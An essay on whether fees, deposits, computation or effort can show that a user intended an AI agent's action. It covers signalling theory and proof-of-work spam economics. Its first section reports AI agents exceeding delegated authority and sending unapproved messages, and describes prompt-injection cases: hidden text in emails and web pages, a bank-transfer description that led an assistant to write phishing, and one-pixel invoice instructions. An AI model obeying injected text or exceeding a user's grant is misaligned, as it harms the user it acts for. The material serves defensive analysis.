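# Economic cost as a signal of user intent for AI agent actions

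## What it means for a user to intend an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on behalf of a person, the user. It may send email, edit files, book travel or pay bills. Some actions are easy to reverse, but consequential actions, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider, are hard or impossible to undo. An agent can take a consequential action that its user never asked for or did not mean.

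One proposed safeguard is a cost requirement, a rule that an action runs only after someone has paid, deposited money, run a computation or made an effort. In theory, only a person who intends the action will bear the cost. Researchers proposed something similar against junk email in the early 1990s. Whether the theory holds for agents depends on what it means to intend an action that a machine carries out, and on how agents come to take actions nobody intended.

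### How a request becomes an action

An agent usually selects its next step with a large language model, which only produces text. A surrounding program turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The program runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a final answer.

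Suppose a user who runs a bakery types "pay the flour supplier's October invoice". The model might call one tool to search her mail, another to open the attached PDF, and then the bank's transfer tool with an account number and an amount. By the time of the transfer, the prompt contains her one sentence plus several emails and an invoice that other people wrote, and the account number comes from those documents.

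### Why outside text can act as a command

The program labels the parts of a prompt. In Codex, each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and tool results have their own label. But the model receives the labels and the text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine can take a query and a customer's name separately, so that nothing in the name can run as a query, but a language model has no such separation. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may follow it.

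In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how little the role labels count. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. Then they applied the probes to text written in the style of a user's message but labeled as a tool result. In one model, the probes still put the probability of user text at about 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded where this confusion of roles was weakest and 70% where it was strongest.

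Prompt injection exploits the weakness. A third party places text in what the agent reads, and that text changes what the agent does. OpenAI classes it as a form of social engineering in *Understanding prompt injections*, and recent examples fit that description. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email about a corporate restructuring which mentions, in passing, that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to look up employee profiles and submit the details to an outside address. In testing, the email worked on ChatGPT half the time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

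### Whether the weakness can be removed

OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", Fortune (2025) reported. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, reports that researchers now broadly agree that the problem can be contained but not solved. Several 2026 papers try to prove this, and their proofs differ in scope.

The most general result is from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Suppose a classifier must use a model's internal representation of a text to tell whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each equally likely. Its lowest possible error is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations, which is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. For single words the overlap is certain,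 since "you" enters the model as the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues argue from this that no defense inside the model can guarantee that untrusted text never sways a decision it shouldn't. For the deeper layers, where context has already altered the representations, they assume the overlap rather than derive it. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee, since an error above zero may still be very small.

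*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a narrower result about wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. A wrapper that rewrites similar prompts in similar ways and leaves safe prompts unchanged cannot make every output safe. The proof does not cover systems that reject some inputs outright.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make the argument that matters most for payments in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, because it would hold even if instructions were perfectly separated from data. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The approval is a claim rather than an instruction, and it may be true. If the agent sees exactly the same thing whether the approval is real or invented by an attacker, any policy must give the refund the same probability in both situations. Raising that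 probability lets more attacks succeed, while lowering it makes more legitimate refunds fail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that such identical-looking situations need not always exist, depending on whether the agent can check things like cryptographic proof of the sender's identity or outside records, or ask the user. A cost requirement could be another such check, because it adds an observation that might differ between the two situations.

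None of this rules out protection outside the model, which Pant and colleagues explicitly exempt. *APEX* (2026) describes a system that checks each proposed action at the moment it would take effect. On AgentDojo, a standard test of injection attacks, the system cut the attack success rate from 17% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 89% to 87%. No attacks succeeded on four of the five other benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the fifth. These strong results depend on correctly translating the user's request into rules, which requires knowing what the user authorized.

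### Identity, authorization and intent

Suppose the baker's agent is about to send €1,840 to the flour supplier. The bank has verified her identity if it has good evidence, from a password or a fingerprint, that the session is hers. That evidence establishes who opened the session but nothing about the transfer, which the agent composed several steps later.

A user authorized a transfer if she gave a permission that covers it. The permission can be specific (this invoice, this account) or standing (any supplier invoice under €2,000). She meant the transfer if she wanted it to happen.

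An action can be authenticated, authorized or intended without being all three. If a hidden line in an email makes the agent pay a stranger, the payment comes from the user's verified session, but she neither authorized nor intended it. If the supplier sends the same invoice twice and the agent pays both under the standing permission, she authorized the second payment but did not intend it. She may also want to pay €5,000 today but lack the authority to do so alone, because the bakery's rules require her partner's signature as well.

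The text of a tool call doesn't show whether the user intended it, since a transfer order reads the same whoever wanted it. Li and Zhao (2026) make this point formally in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. If *A* is the authority the user granted and auth(*a*) is the authority an action *a* exercises, the action stays within bounds when auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*. Li and Zhao call an action aligned only if it also accomplishes what the user intended and is free of injected control, so an action can meet one of these conditions and fail another. They argue that because *A* is absent from the text the model receives, training the model cannot ensure alignment, and a separate mechanism with a record of *A* has to check each action.

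### The payment to Alice

An action can be legitimate even when outside text caused it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, which *APEX* also uses. A user asks the agent to pay Alice but does not give her account number, so the agent has to find it in a banking tool or a document. What it finds determines where the money goes, and without it there would be no transfer. The user still authorized the payment, because she chose Alice and the document supplied a detail she had left open. If the document had instead led the agent to pay Mallory, outside text would again have caused the payment, but the user would not have authorized it.

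Ahad and colleagues tested guardrails that look for outside influence on an agent's action. They built 24 cases in which one needed value, such as the account number, moved from the user's request to a legitimate tool result, while the permission, action and recipient stayed the same. They then scored how strongly the user's words, as against untrusted text, supported the action. In all 24 cases, the harmless change made the action look more like an attack. With a Llama model as the scorer, this change shifted the score by an average of 1.18, while switching from the authorized action to an unauthorized one shifted it by only 0.53. With the alarm set so that no legitimate action triggered it, it caught a quarter of the unauthorized ones. Because the cases are constructed, they don't give an error rate for guardrails in use, but they show that influence and authority are different quantities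 and that measuring influence is a poor way to assess authority.

In *APEX*, the system records what the user has authorized before the agent reads any outside text. It turns the user's request into a fixed contract that lists the permitted effects and, for each input, where its value may come from. In Alice's case, the contract could permit one transfer, to the account number that a named lookup returns for her. An account number from an unrelated web page would fail the check.

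But if a fraudster has altered Alice's entry in the document that the contract names, the agent gets the wrong account number from a permitted source. *APEX* excludes harms of this type from its guarantee, treating them as gaps in the user's own authorization. Its example is a user who tells the agent to answer an email using the email's thread, when an attacker controls what the answer will contain. With the altered entry, the user has in a sense authorized a payment to whatever account the document listed, even though she meant to pay Alice.

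### Four ways a command can be wrong

The table sorts wrong commands by origin, using the baker's payment as the example. Mistakes take up two rows because either the user or the agent can make them.

| Kind of command | Example | Is the user's identity genuine? | Did she authorize the payment? | Did she mean it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected by a third party | Hidden text in an email makes the agent pay a stranger | Yes | No | No |
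| Sent by an impostor | A thief with her unlocked phone orders a transfer | No, though the check may pass | No | No |
| Mistaken by the user | She types €18,400 for €1,840 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misread by the agent | Told to pay the October invoice, the agent pays every open one | Yes | No | No |
| Given by a deceived user | She orders a payment to a fraudster's account that she takes for the supplier's | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a false belief |

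Injection and imposture differ in the channel the attacker uses. An impostor reaches the agent the way the user does, through her device or her login. An attacker who forges her words inside an email is still injecting text, and so is the fraudster who altered Alice's entry, although that entry contains no instruction. Forged words can be very effective. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let one model refine its emails against an email assistant that had no permission to send anything, the assistant sent a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user.

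An agent can misread what a user intends even when no attacker is involved. In another of their experiments, a user delegated a certain range of tasks to the agent, and a colleague later requested something outside that range. Three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, carried out the request anyway in 30% to 36% of cases. The rate fell to between 7% and 25% when the conversation included earlier examples of proper requests. They also tested emails that combined a permitted internal task with a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. One model sent the outside message in 65% of scenarios, another in 34% and a third in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed her approval, the first model's rate dropped to 12% and the other two sent none. This counts somewhat against Li and Zhao's claim that granted authority is missing from what the model reads,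 since it is sometimes missing because the user did not write it down.

A deceived user is a different case, because her command is sincere and the agent carries it out correctly. The standard example is invoice fraud, which a recent campaign combined with injection. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that Sublime Security observed in October 2026, most of them sent to financial controllers. They carried invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company, along with notes in the name of the target's own chief executive or co-founder and a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also contained instructions for any agent reading the inbox, hidden in white one-pixel type and invisible characters. A resulting payment order would come from a deceived user if a controller fell for the visible text, and from injection if an agent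 acted on the hidden text.

### What the cost can be, and who bears it

A cost requirement can take several forms. A payment is money that the payer does not get back, such as a fee for each transfer or message. A deposit is money that the payer puts at risk before the act and gets back unless someone judges the act abusive. A computation uses processor time and electricity to solve a puzzle, and the solution serves as proof of work, which is easy-to-check evidence that a computer has done the computation. Human effort can mean typing out the recipient's name, sitting through a delay or, at the least demanding, reading an approval prompt and clicking on it.

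Different parties can bear any of these costs. The user can bear the cost herself by taking out her card or typing the supplier's name. The agent can bear it using the user's funds. Agent payment protocols already let software pay without a person present, and the agent can solve a puzzle on a server the user rents. Whoever wrote the outside text can bear the cost if the agent acts only on messages whose senders have paid or left a deposit.

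There is already a case like that last arrangement, in which the people who wrote an injection paid to deliver it. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested the assistant in a Dutch bank's app, which answers customers' questions about their accounts. They sent a customer account €0.02 and put an injection in the transfer's description field. A routine question about recent transactions then brought the text into the prompt, and the assistant produced a phishing message aimed at the customer. The two cents went to the victim as an ordinary transfer, and nobody had set them as a price for reaching the assistant.

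## When a cost is evidence of intent

The two-cent payment that carried a prompt injection into Bunq's assistant was not evidence of good faith, because an attacker could send it as easily as an ordinary customer. A cost is evidence of intent only if people who intend an action bear it more often than people who don't. In the 1970s, economists worked out when this happens for job applicants, and their reasoning leads to a simple condition for agents.

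### Spence's job market

Employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, and asking doesn't help because every applicant has a reason to sound capable. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when employers could learn about productivity from something applicants acquire at a cost, such as education. He counted time and mental strain as costs, along with money. For simplicity, he also assumed that education does not raise productivity.

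In the example, a member of Group I produces 1 for the employer and a member of Group II produces 2. An amount *y* of education costs a member of Group I *y* and a member of Group II *y*/2. Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least *y*\* of education belongs to Group II, and so pays them 2 and everyone else 1. No applicant will then get more than *y*\*, because the extra education costs something and doesn't raise the wage. An amount between zero and *y*\* doesn't raise the wage either, so each applicant chooses either none or exactly *y*\*.

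Someone in Group I ends up with 1 without education and 2 − *y*\* with it, so he skips it if *y*\* is above 1. Someone in Group II ends up with 1 without education and 2 − *y*\*/2 with it, so she gets it if *y*\* is below 2. If the required level *y*\* is between 1 and 2, the two groups choose differently and the employer can identify every applicant's group correctly. At *y*\* = 1.5, for example, education would leave a member of Group I with 0.5 instead of 1, and a member of Group II with 1.25 instead of 1.

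This outcome is stable because the employer's belief turns out to be true. He learns how productive people are some time after hiring them and adjusts the wages he offers the next applicants. If he set *y*\* at 0.8, members of Group I would study too, since they would end up with 1.2. He would soon notice that some of his educated workers produce only 1, and he would stop paying 2 for the credential.

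Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, gave the condition in a general form. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the productivities of the two groups, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ what a unit of education costs each of them. The required level *e*\* must satisfy

(*f*₂ − *f*₁)/*c*₁ < *e*\* < (*f*₂ − *f*₁)/*c*₂.

With the numbers above, this again gives a range from 1 to 2. If the unit costs are equal, the two ends of the range coincide and no level lies between them. Everyone then faces the same wages and costs and so makes the same choice (pooling), and the employer learns nothing from it.

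Pooling can waste effort. Suppose half of all applicants belong to each group, and the employer pays 1 to people without the credential and 1.5, the average productivity of all applicants, to people with it. As long as *y*\* is below 0.5, everyone studies, including Group I, because the raise is worth more than the effort. The employer has no reason to change the rule, since his educated workers do produce 1.5 on average. As Spence put it, "there can be stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information." A confirmation step that every user completes, whatever the agent is about to do, could likewise convey no information about intent.

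Unequal costs don't guarantee that a signal will separate the two groups either, because every available level may be too low to deter one group or too high for the other. If people could get education only in amounts of 1 or 3, for example, the smaller amount would not deter Group I and the larger would be too expensive even for Group II.

### From handicaps to the cost of cheating

Biologists had a similar puzzle with the peacock's tail, which makes him easier for predators to spot and harder for him to escape them, yet peahens seem to prefer males with long tails. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that peahens benefit from this preference because the tail is a burden. A male who has survived with a long tail has passed a test that a weaker male would have failed, so a weak male can't bluff. Zahavi called such traits handicaps, and his handicap principle holds that a signal must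 burden its sender to be reliable.

Many biologists doubted this at first. It became widely accepted only after Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) presented a mathematical model, according to Fromhage's *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (2022). In Grafen's main example, a male who displays at the minimum level survives with probability *q*, which stands for his quality. If he displays at a higher level *a*, his chance of survival falls to *q* to the power *a*. Doubling the display from 1 to 2 lowers a strong male's chance from 0.8 to 0.64, a loss of 20%, and a weak male's from 0.3 to 0.09, a loss of 70%. Better males therefore display more, and females can correctly infer a male's quality from his display.

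Grafen also proved more generally that in any stable system of this kind where better males advertise more, the signals are honest and costly, and they cost worse males more relative to what those males would gain. He concluded that Zahavi had been right. The example also matters for pricing because how much a good male must display depends on how bad the worst male is. Each male has to outdo the ones just below him, so as the worst male's chance of survival approaches zero, the display a good male needs grows without limit.

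The handicap principle became the standard explanation of honest signals once it seemed to have been proved. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes how the idea entered most textbooks on animal behavior and then spread to anthropology and psychology, where researchers used it to explain generosity, risk-taking and religious rituals. The idea was easy to believe because many honest signals visibly burden the signaler, and Grafen's mathematics was hard to check.

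Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. A weak male in the model refrains from a large display because the extra display would cost him more than he would gain by fooling females. This potential loss keeps the signal honest, not the cost that strong males actually bear. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) generalises the criticism and argues that signals are honest when different types of signaller face different trade-offs between a signal's cost and its benefit. If everyone faces the same trade-off, everyone sends the same signal, however costly it is.

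*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) derives the full set of honest equilibria for a broad class of signalling models and finds that the cost to honest signallers has no effect on whether honesty is stable. That cost can be positive, zero or even negative, in which case sending the signal is itself a benefit. For example, a child who tells her parents about a good grade incurs no cost, and they can usually believe her.

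Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two views against each other with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer secretly made some players high-quality senders and others low-quality senders. Every sender chose one of two signals, and a receiver who saw only the signal decided whether to give the sender a prize of 1,200 forints. Receivers earned money for rewarding high-quality senders and turning down low-quality ones. The researchers varied how much more the stronger signal cost than the weaker one:

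- When the two signals cost the same, 49% of signals matched the sender's type, which is what guessing would produce.
- When the stronger signal cost everyone 1,500 forints more, 56% matched.
- When it cost low-quality senders 1,500 more but high-quality senders only 200 more, 71% matched.

The experiment also varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the stronger signal, got it free or received 100 forints for using it. The shares of matching signals were 60%, 57% and 59% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the cost of faking mattered a great deal, but the cost to honest senders did not. The effect was still much weaker than theory predicts. Even in the most favorable condition, where the payoffs met the theoretical requirements for complete separation, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time.

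Both sides of the dispute agree that a uniform burden with uniform benefits is uninformative. Grafen himself wrote that a display could not work if it burdened good and bad males equally. They disagree about whether the burden of honest signals explains their honesty. This disagreement has practical consequences for a cost requirement. Someone who makes an approval step more tedious for the user because they think tedium proves sincerity is repeating Zahavi's argument. On the critics' account, the tedium helps only to the extent that it would deter someone who did not mean the action, and any part of it that burdens only the user is wasted.

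Számadó and colleagues also stress that separation can come from differences in benefit. They cite the biologist Charles Godfray's model of begging chicks, in which begging can be an honest sign of hunger. A hungry chick gains more from a mouthful of food than a fed one, so it may accept a cost of begging that a fed chick would not. A flat fee for agent actions charges everyone the same amount, so it would also have to rely on differences in benefit.

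### Costs paid in advance and costs of backing out

A government that threatens to go to war has to show what it intends to do, whereas Spence's applicants and Zahavi's peacocks show what they are like. The government's problem is closer to that of a user and her agent. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to show intent. A leader can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilize troops. Or a leader can tie hands by creating a cost that arises only if he fails to follow through. A public threat does this if voters would punish him for abandoning it.

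In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Part of the attraction is that troops cost money whether or not the leader is serious, whereas voters punish only a leader who backs down. The voters' punishment is therefore close to what critics of the handicap principle describe, a penalty for cheating that honest signallers avoid.

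Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's distinction combines two separate properties: when the signaller pays, and whether the payment depends on what he does later. Varying each property independently gives four kinds of cost. The table adds an example of each for agents.

| Kind of cost | When it falls due | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for an agent's action |
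|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Before | No | A fee for each transfer, or a computation |
| Reducible | Before | Yes | A refundable deposit |
| Installment | After | No | A year's subscription to an identity service, with monthly bills |
| Tied hands | After | Yes | A penalty that the requester owes only if the request proves fraudulent |

Quek then ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of cost. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high. Reducible costs made it more credible even when they were low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in a survey experiment that both of Fearon's signals affected how decision makers from Israel's parliament judged a leader's resolve.

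These experiments measured whether observers believe a signal, but a bank that relies on a fee needs to know whether the signal is accurate, and people can believe an inaccurate signal. The analogy is also imperfect because an opponent can test a threat by calling it, and everyone then sees whether the leader follows through. No comparable event shows whether a user meant to make a bank transfer. Someone has to decide that afterward, and a deposit or penalty works only as well as that person judges the user's intent.

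### The condition for an agent's action

Suppose a service charges every user the same fee *c* before an agent can take a consequential action. Let *V* be the value to the user of having the agent take the action. *V* is usually much less than the value of the action itself, because the user can often do the same thing another way. For example, if a baker's agent doesn't pay her flour supplier, she can pay through her banking app. The user will pay the fee if *V* > *c*.

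Now take an attacker who has to pay the fee himself. If he succeeds he gains *G*, and his chance of success is *s*, so an attempt is worth *sG* to him on average. He will pay if *sG* > *c*. The user pays and the attacker doesn't when

*sG* < *c* < *V*.

The fee can work even though the user and the attacker pay the same amount, because they stand to gain different amounts. In Spence's market, an identical fee would have been useless. A suitable fee exists only if *V* is greater than *sG*, meaning that the action is worth more to the user than an attempted theft is worth to the attacker.

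Often there is no fee that a user would pay and a thief wouldn't. Suppose an action is worth $2 to the user, and a thief would have a 5% chance of stealing $500. An attempt is worth $25 to the thief, so only a fee above $25 will deter him, but the user won't pay more than $2. At $1 they both pay, and at $30 neither does, so the outcome is pooling in both cases. Fees between $2 and $25 are worse than useless because only the thief pays them. With a fee of $10, payment would be a reason to suspect theft.

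Other defenses can help by lowering *s*. A $2 fee would deter the thief in this example only if his chance of success were below 0.4%. Even 0.56%, the highest attack success rate recorded with the *APEX* system, would make a $500 theft worth $2.80 per attempt. That rate comes from a benchmark rather than real thefts, but it gives a sense of how good the other defenses would have to be for a small fee to deter theft.

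Money transfers are a particularly hard case because the thief's gain grows with the amount, while the user's convenience does not. Suppose the agent saves the baker ten minutes, which she values at €5, by paying the €1,840 invoice. A thief with a 5% chance of diverting the payment has an expected gain of €92. If the invoice were for €18,400, his expected gain would be €920, but the agent would still save her only ten minutes.

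A fee can work better as a signal of intent for file deletion, because it has to exceed only what the attacker gains, however much the user loses. A vandal who would wipe the baker's records for fun may not be willing to pay even €3 to do it, although the baker would lose years of work. If he could demand a ransom for the records, he would gain much more, and the fee would have to be larger too.

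The value of *s* also depends on when the attacker pays. The 5% in the example assumes that he pays for every attempt, as he would if every email needed a stamp. If he pays only when an agent is about to make the transfer, most failed attempts cost him nothing. If half of the attempts that get this far succeed, each has an expected value of $250, and a $26 fee will not stop him. Attackers also differ, so the fee has to exceed the expected gain of the most successful one it is meant to deter. Honest users pay this fee too, so the amount they pay depends on the attackers, as with Grafen's peacocks.

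### What a payment does to the odds

Separation is rarely complete. Some users value an action at less than the fee, and some attackers will pay because they misjudge their chances or don't care about the money. Bayes' rule shows how much a payment is worth as evidence in such cases. If *g* is the share of requests that are genuine, *p* the share of genuine requesters who pay and *f* the share of false requesters who pay, then

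P(genuine | paid) = *gp* / (*gp* + (1 − *g*)*f*).

Suppose 99% of requests are genuine, and 95% of genuine requesters pay a fee but only 1% of false ones do. Out of 10,000 requests, 9,900 are genuine and 100 are false. The service receives payment for 9,405 genuine requests and one false one, so a paid request has about a 99.99% chance of being genuine. The fee reduces the number of false requests that go through from 100 to one.

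It also blocks 495 genuine requests along with the 99 false ones. Failing to pay is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, since 83% of the blocked requests were genuine. This happens because false requests are rare. Only 5% of the 9,900 genuine requesters fail to pay, but they still outnumber all the attackers.

A payment multiplies the odds that a request is genuine by *p*/*f*. In this example, the odds are 99 to 1 before anyone pays and *p*/*f* is 95, so a payment raises the odds to 9,405 to 1. If both kinds of requester pay equally often, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.99, whatever the fee. If genuine requesters pay less often than false ones, a payment lowers the probability. With the $10 fee on the $2 action, perhaps 10% of genuine requesters and 90% of thieves would pay. The probability that a paid request is genuine would then be about 0.92, down from 0.99.

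The fee can also cost more than the thefts it prevents. To deter attackers it must be higher than *sG*, and in the example 95 genuine requesters pay it for every attacker who stays away. Total fees are therefore more than 95 times what those attackers expected to steal. For a more valuable action, worth $60 to most users, with a $30 fee and the same $25 expected gain for the thief, genuine users would pay about $282,000 to prevent thefts worth about $2,500. The service could return some of that money through lower prices, but if users spent computation or time instead, nobody could return it.

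Spence found something similar in his job market model. The more productive group can gain from signaling only if the less productive group's share of the population is greater than the ratio of the more productive group's unit cost of education to the less productive group's. If the groups are equally large and the more productive one pays half as much for education, everyone would be better off if nobody signaled. If only 1% of applicants were unproductive, the productive ones could benefit only if education cost them less than a hundredth of what it cost the others. A cost requirement for agents resembles the 1% case, since most requests are presumably genuine. It makes more sense when victims lose far more than attackers gain, as with the baker's deleted records, because a fee that is large for the attacker can then be small next to the damage.

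All of these rates are assumptions, and some would be hard to measure. Spence's employer learns how productive his workers are after he hires them. A bank similarly learns about false payments when customers complain. It learns much less about the genuine requests that a fee blocked, because those never became payments and the users may have given up. Spence noticed that an employer whose beliefs keep a group out of the market also gets no evidence that could prove him wrong. A service that looked only at complaints could easily conclude that its fee was working well, even if it blocked many genuine requests.

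### What the proposal assumes

The inequality *sG* < *c* < *V* takes several things for granted, as does Spence's model. An applicant in his market pays for his own education and knows what he is buying. What he gets also describes a lasting trait, so he can show the same diploma to every employer. None of this holds automatically when an agent acts for someone. Using a cost as evidence of what a user meant requires five premises:

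1. The false requester bears the cost. If a hijacked agent pays with its user's money, the attacker's cost is zero and no fee will deter him.

2. The cost exceeds what the false requester expects to gain. In other words, *c* must be greater than *sG*, including for attackers who are better informed or more skilled than average.

3. The genuine user will still pay. *V* must be greater than *c*, and this has to be true of small errands as well as large ones if the rule applies to both.

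4. The payment counts only for this action. A diploma can serve for many applications because productivity stays with the person. Intent concerns one transfer, to one recipient, for one amount. If the fee for the flour invoice could also release a payment to a stranger, it would be no evidence that the baker wanted to pay the stranger.

5. The payer knows what the action is. A baker who pays the fee on a transfer of €18,400, thinking that it is €1,840, has shown that she wants to pay her supplier but not that she wants to pay this sum. Users who mistype an amount or believe a fraudster will probably pay about as often as anyone else, since they think their requests are in order. For such requests *p* and *f* are nearly equal, and even a high fee leaves the odds where they were.

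## Computation as the price: proof of work against spam and bots

Engineers have argued about these premises longest over junk email, where the proposal was to make senders spend computer time. Dwork and Naor first proposed this in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). They thought email invited abuse because a sender could reach many people at almost no cost. Charging money would change that, but they didn't want a note to a friend to cost about as much as a postage stamp. Instead, they proposed that the sender's computer work for some seconds on each message. Someone who writes a few letters a day would hardly notice, but at ten seconds each, sending 100,000 messages would take more than eleven days of computing.

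### The pricing function

Dwork and Naor called the computation a pricing function and required three things of it:

- It is moderately hard to compute. In their example it takes ten seconds.
- It is easy to check. The recipient needs about a hundredth of a second.
- It gives no discount for bulk. Computing it for a thousand messages takes about a thousand times as long as for one.

The last requirement excludes some puzzles that look suitable. In one family they considered, a sender could do some preparatory work once, store the results and then solve every later puzzle much faster. A spammer would then need very little computation per message, while a person sending one letter would still need the full amount.

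Their simplest pricing function uses square roots. The sender receives a number *x* and a prime number *p* of about 1,024 binary digits, and must find a *y* whose square leaves the remainder *x* when divided by *p*. The recipient can check *y* with one multiplication, but the best known methods for finding it take roughly a thousand, and a longer prime widens this gap.

To send a message *m* to a destination *d* at time *t*, the sender computes

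*y* = *f*(*h*(*m*, *t*, *d*)).

Here *f* is the pricing function and *h* is a hash function, which condenses a text of any length into a short number that changes unpredictably if the text changes at all. The recipient's mail program receives *y*, *m* and *t*, and discards the message if *y* is wrong or *t* is too far from the current time. Because *y* depends on the message, the time and the recipient, it is useless for any other email. The scheme therefore satisfies the premise that whatever a user spends must count for only one action.

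Some bulk mail is welcome, such as a conference's call for papers. To allow it, Dwork and Naor added a shortcut, a secret that makes *f* easy to compute. A central authority would hold the secret and share it with trusted agents, who would compute the answers for approved mailings for a fee. Each user could also keep a list of frequent correspondents whose mail needed no computation, so even the original design applied the puzzle mostly to strangers.

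### One Hashcash stamp

Adam Back proposed a simpler scheme in 1997 without knowing of this work, and described it fully in *Hashcash* (Back, 2002). The scheme needs no central authority and no secret.

Suppose a flour supplier wants to email a baker. His mail program writes a line of text containing her address, the date and a counter that starts at a random value. It then computes the line's hash, a string of bits that looks random. If the baker requires the hash to start with 20 zeros, the program keeps adding one to the counter and rehashing the line until it does. Each attempt has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of success, so the program needs about a million attempts on average, though the number varies widely. Requiring one more zero doubles the expected work.

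The supplier's program attaches the successful line to the email as a stamp. The baker's program computes a single hash to confirm the zeros. It also checks that the address is hers, the date is recent and the stamp is not on its list of used stamps. The date lets the program delete old entries, so the list doesn't grow forever.

This stamp names the recipient and the time but not the message. The supplier's computer could therefore finish the puzzle before he wrote the message, and the stamp would be valid for whatever he wrote. This is hardly a problem for stopping spam, because a spammer still needs a new stamp for every recipient, but it would be a serious one for an agent, since a stamp addressed to a bank would be valid for any transfer. Back also noted that an attacker could spend a year computing stamps that all carry the same future date, then use them to overload a server on that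 day. He suggested including a public value that nobody can predict, such as the week's winning lottery numbers.

Bitcoin later used a similar puzzle to decide the order of entries in a shared ledger. That work is not evidence that anyone intended to make a payment.

### How hard the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, described the computation as evidence that senders believe their email is worth receiving, and asked how many seconds of it would stop spam. They published a corrected version in September 2004 after a reader found an arithmetic error.

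Laurie and Clayton first estimated normal use. Of the roughly 72 billion emails sent each day, about 25 billion were legitimate, or about 100 for each of some 260 million computers. Mailing lists accounted for roughly 40% of these, and they assumed that list operators would not have to solve a puzzle for every subscriber. This left about 60 emails per machine per day.

Laurie and Clayton next calculated how many emails a spammer has to send to make a living. A basic machine, its electricity and its share of an internet connection cost about $1 a day. A spammer with a hundred machines would also want to earn about $100 a day, or another $1 per machine. Spammers were charging advertisers around 0.005 cents per email, but they had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. About three recipients in 100,000 bought something, so an advertiser paying 0.1 cents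 per email would spend about $33 per sale, which some could afford because a mortgage lead was worth $50. At that price, a machine has to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. Limiting it to that number requires each puzzle to take about 43 seconds, which is the 86,400 seconds in a day divided by 2,000.

An average user has an apparent margin of 33, because 2,000 is 33 times 60. Laurie and Clayton divided that margin by four, leaving 8, because spammers would buy fast machines while everyone else used what they had. Four was the smallest difference in speed that anyone had achieved between slow and fast computers.

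They thought it more realistic that spammers would steal their computing power. In January 2004 the MyDoom virus had infected one in 85 customers at a large British internet provider, a rate that would mean three million machines worldwide. If spammers control a million machines and spam is to stay at 1% of legitimate email, each stolen machine must be limited to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle has to take 346 seconds. That limit is about 4 times average use. It needs no correction for speed, because the stolen machines are of the same mixed quality as everyone else's.

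Some people send far more email than average, so Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's logs for about 50,000 of the provider's customers. They first removed 150 customers whose machines were infected, exploited or misconfigured.

| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers steal a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Daily limit per machine | 2,000 emails | 250 emails |
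| Margin over average use | 8 | 4 |
| Customers who exceeded the margin that day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Hourly limit per machine | 83 emails | 11 emails |
| Legitimate users whom the hourly limit would hinder | 5% | 13% |

The hourly limits matter because a spammer's machine runs day and night, while many people switched theirs on shortly before sending mail. At 346 seconds of computation per email, ten emails would take nearly an hour.

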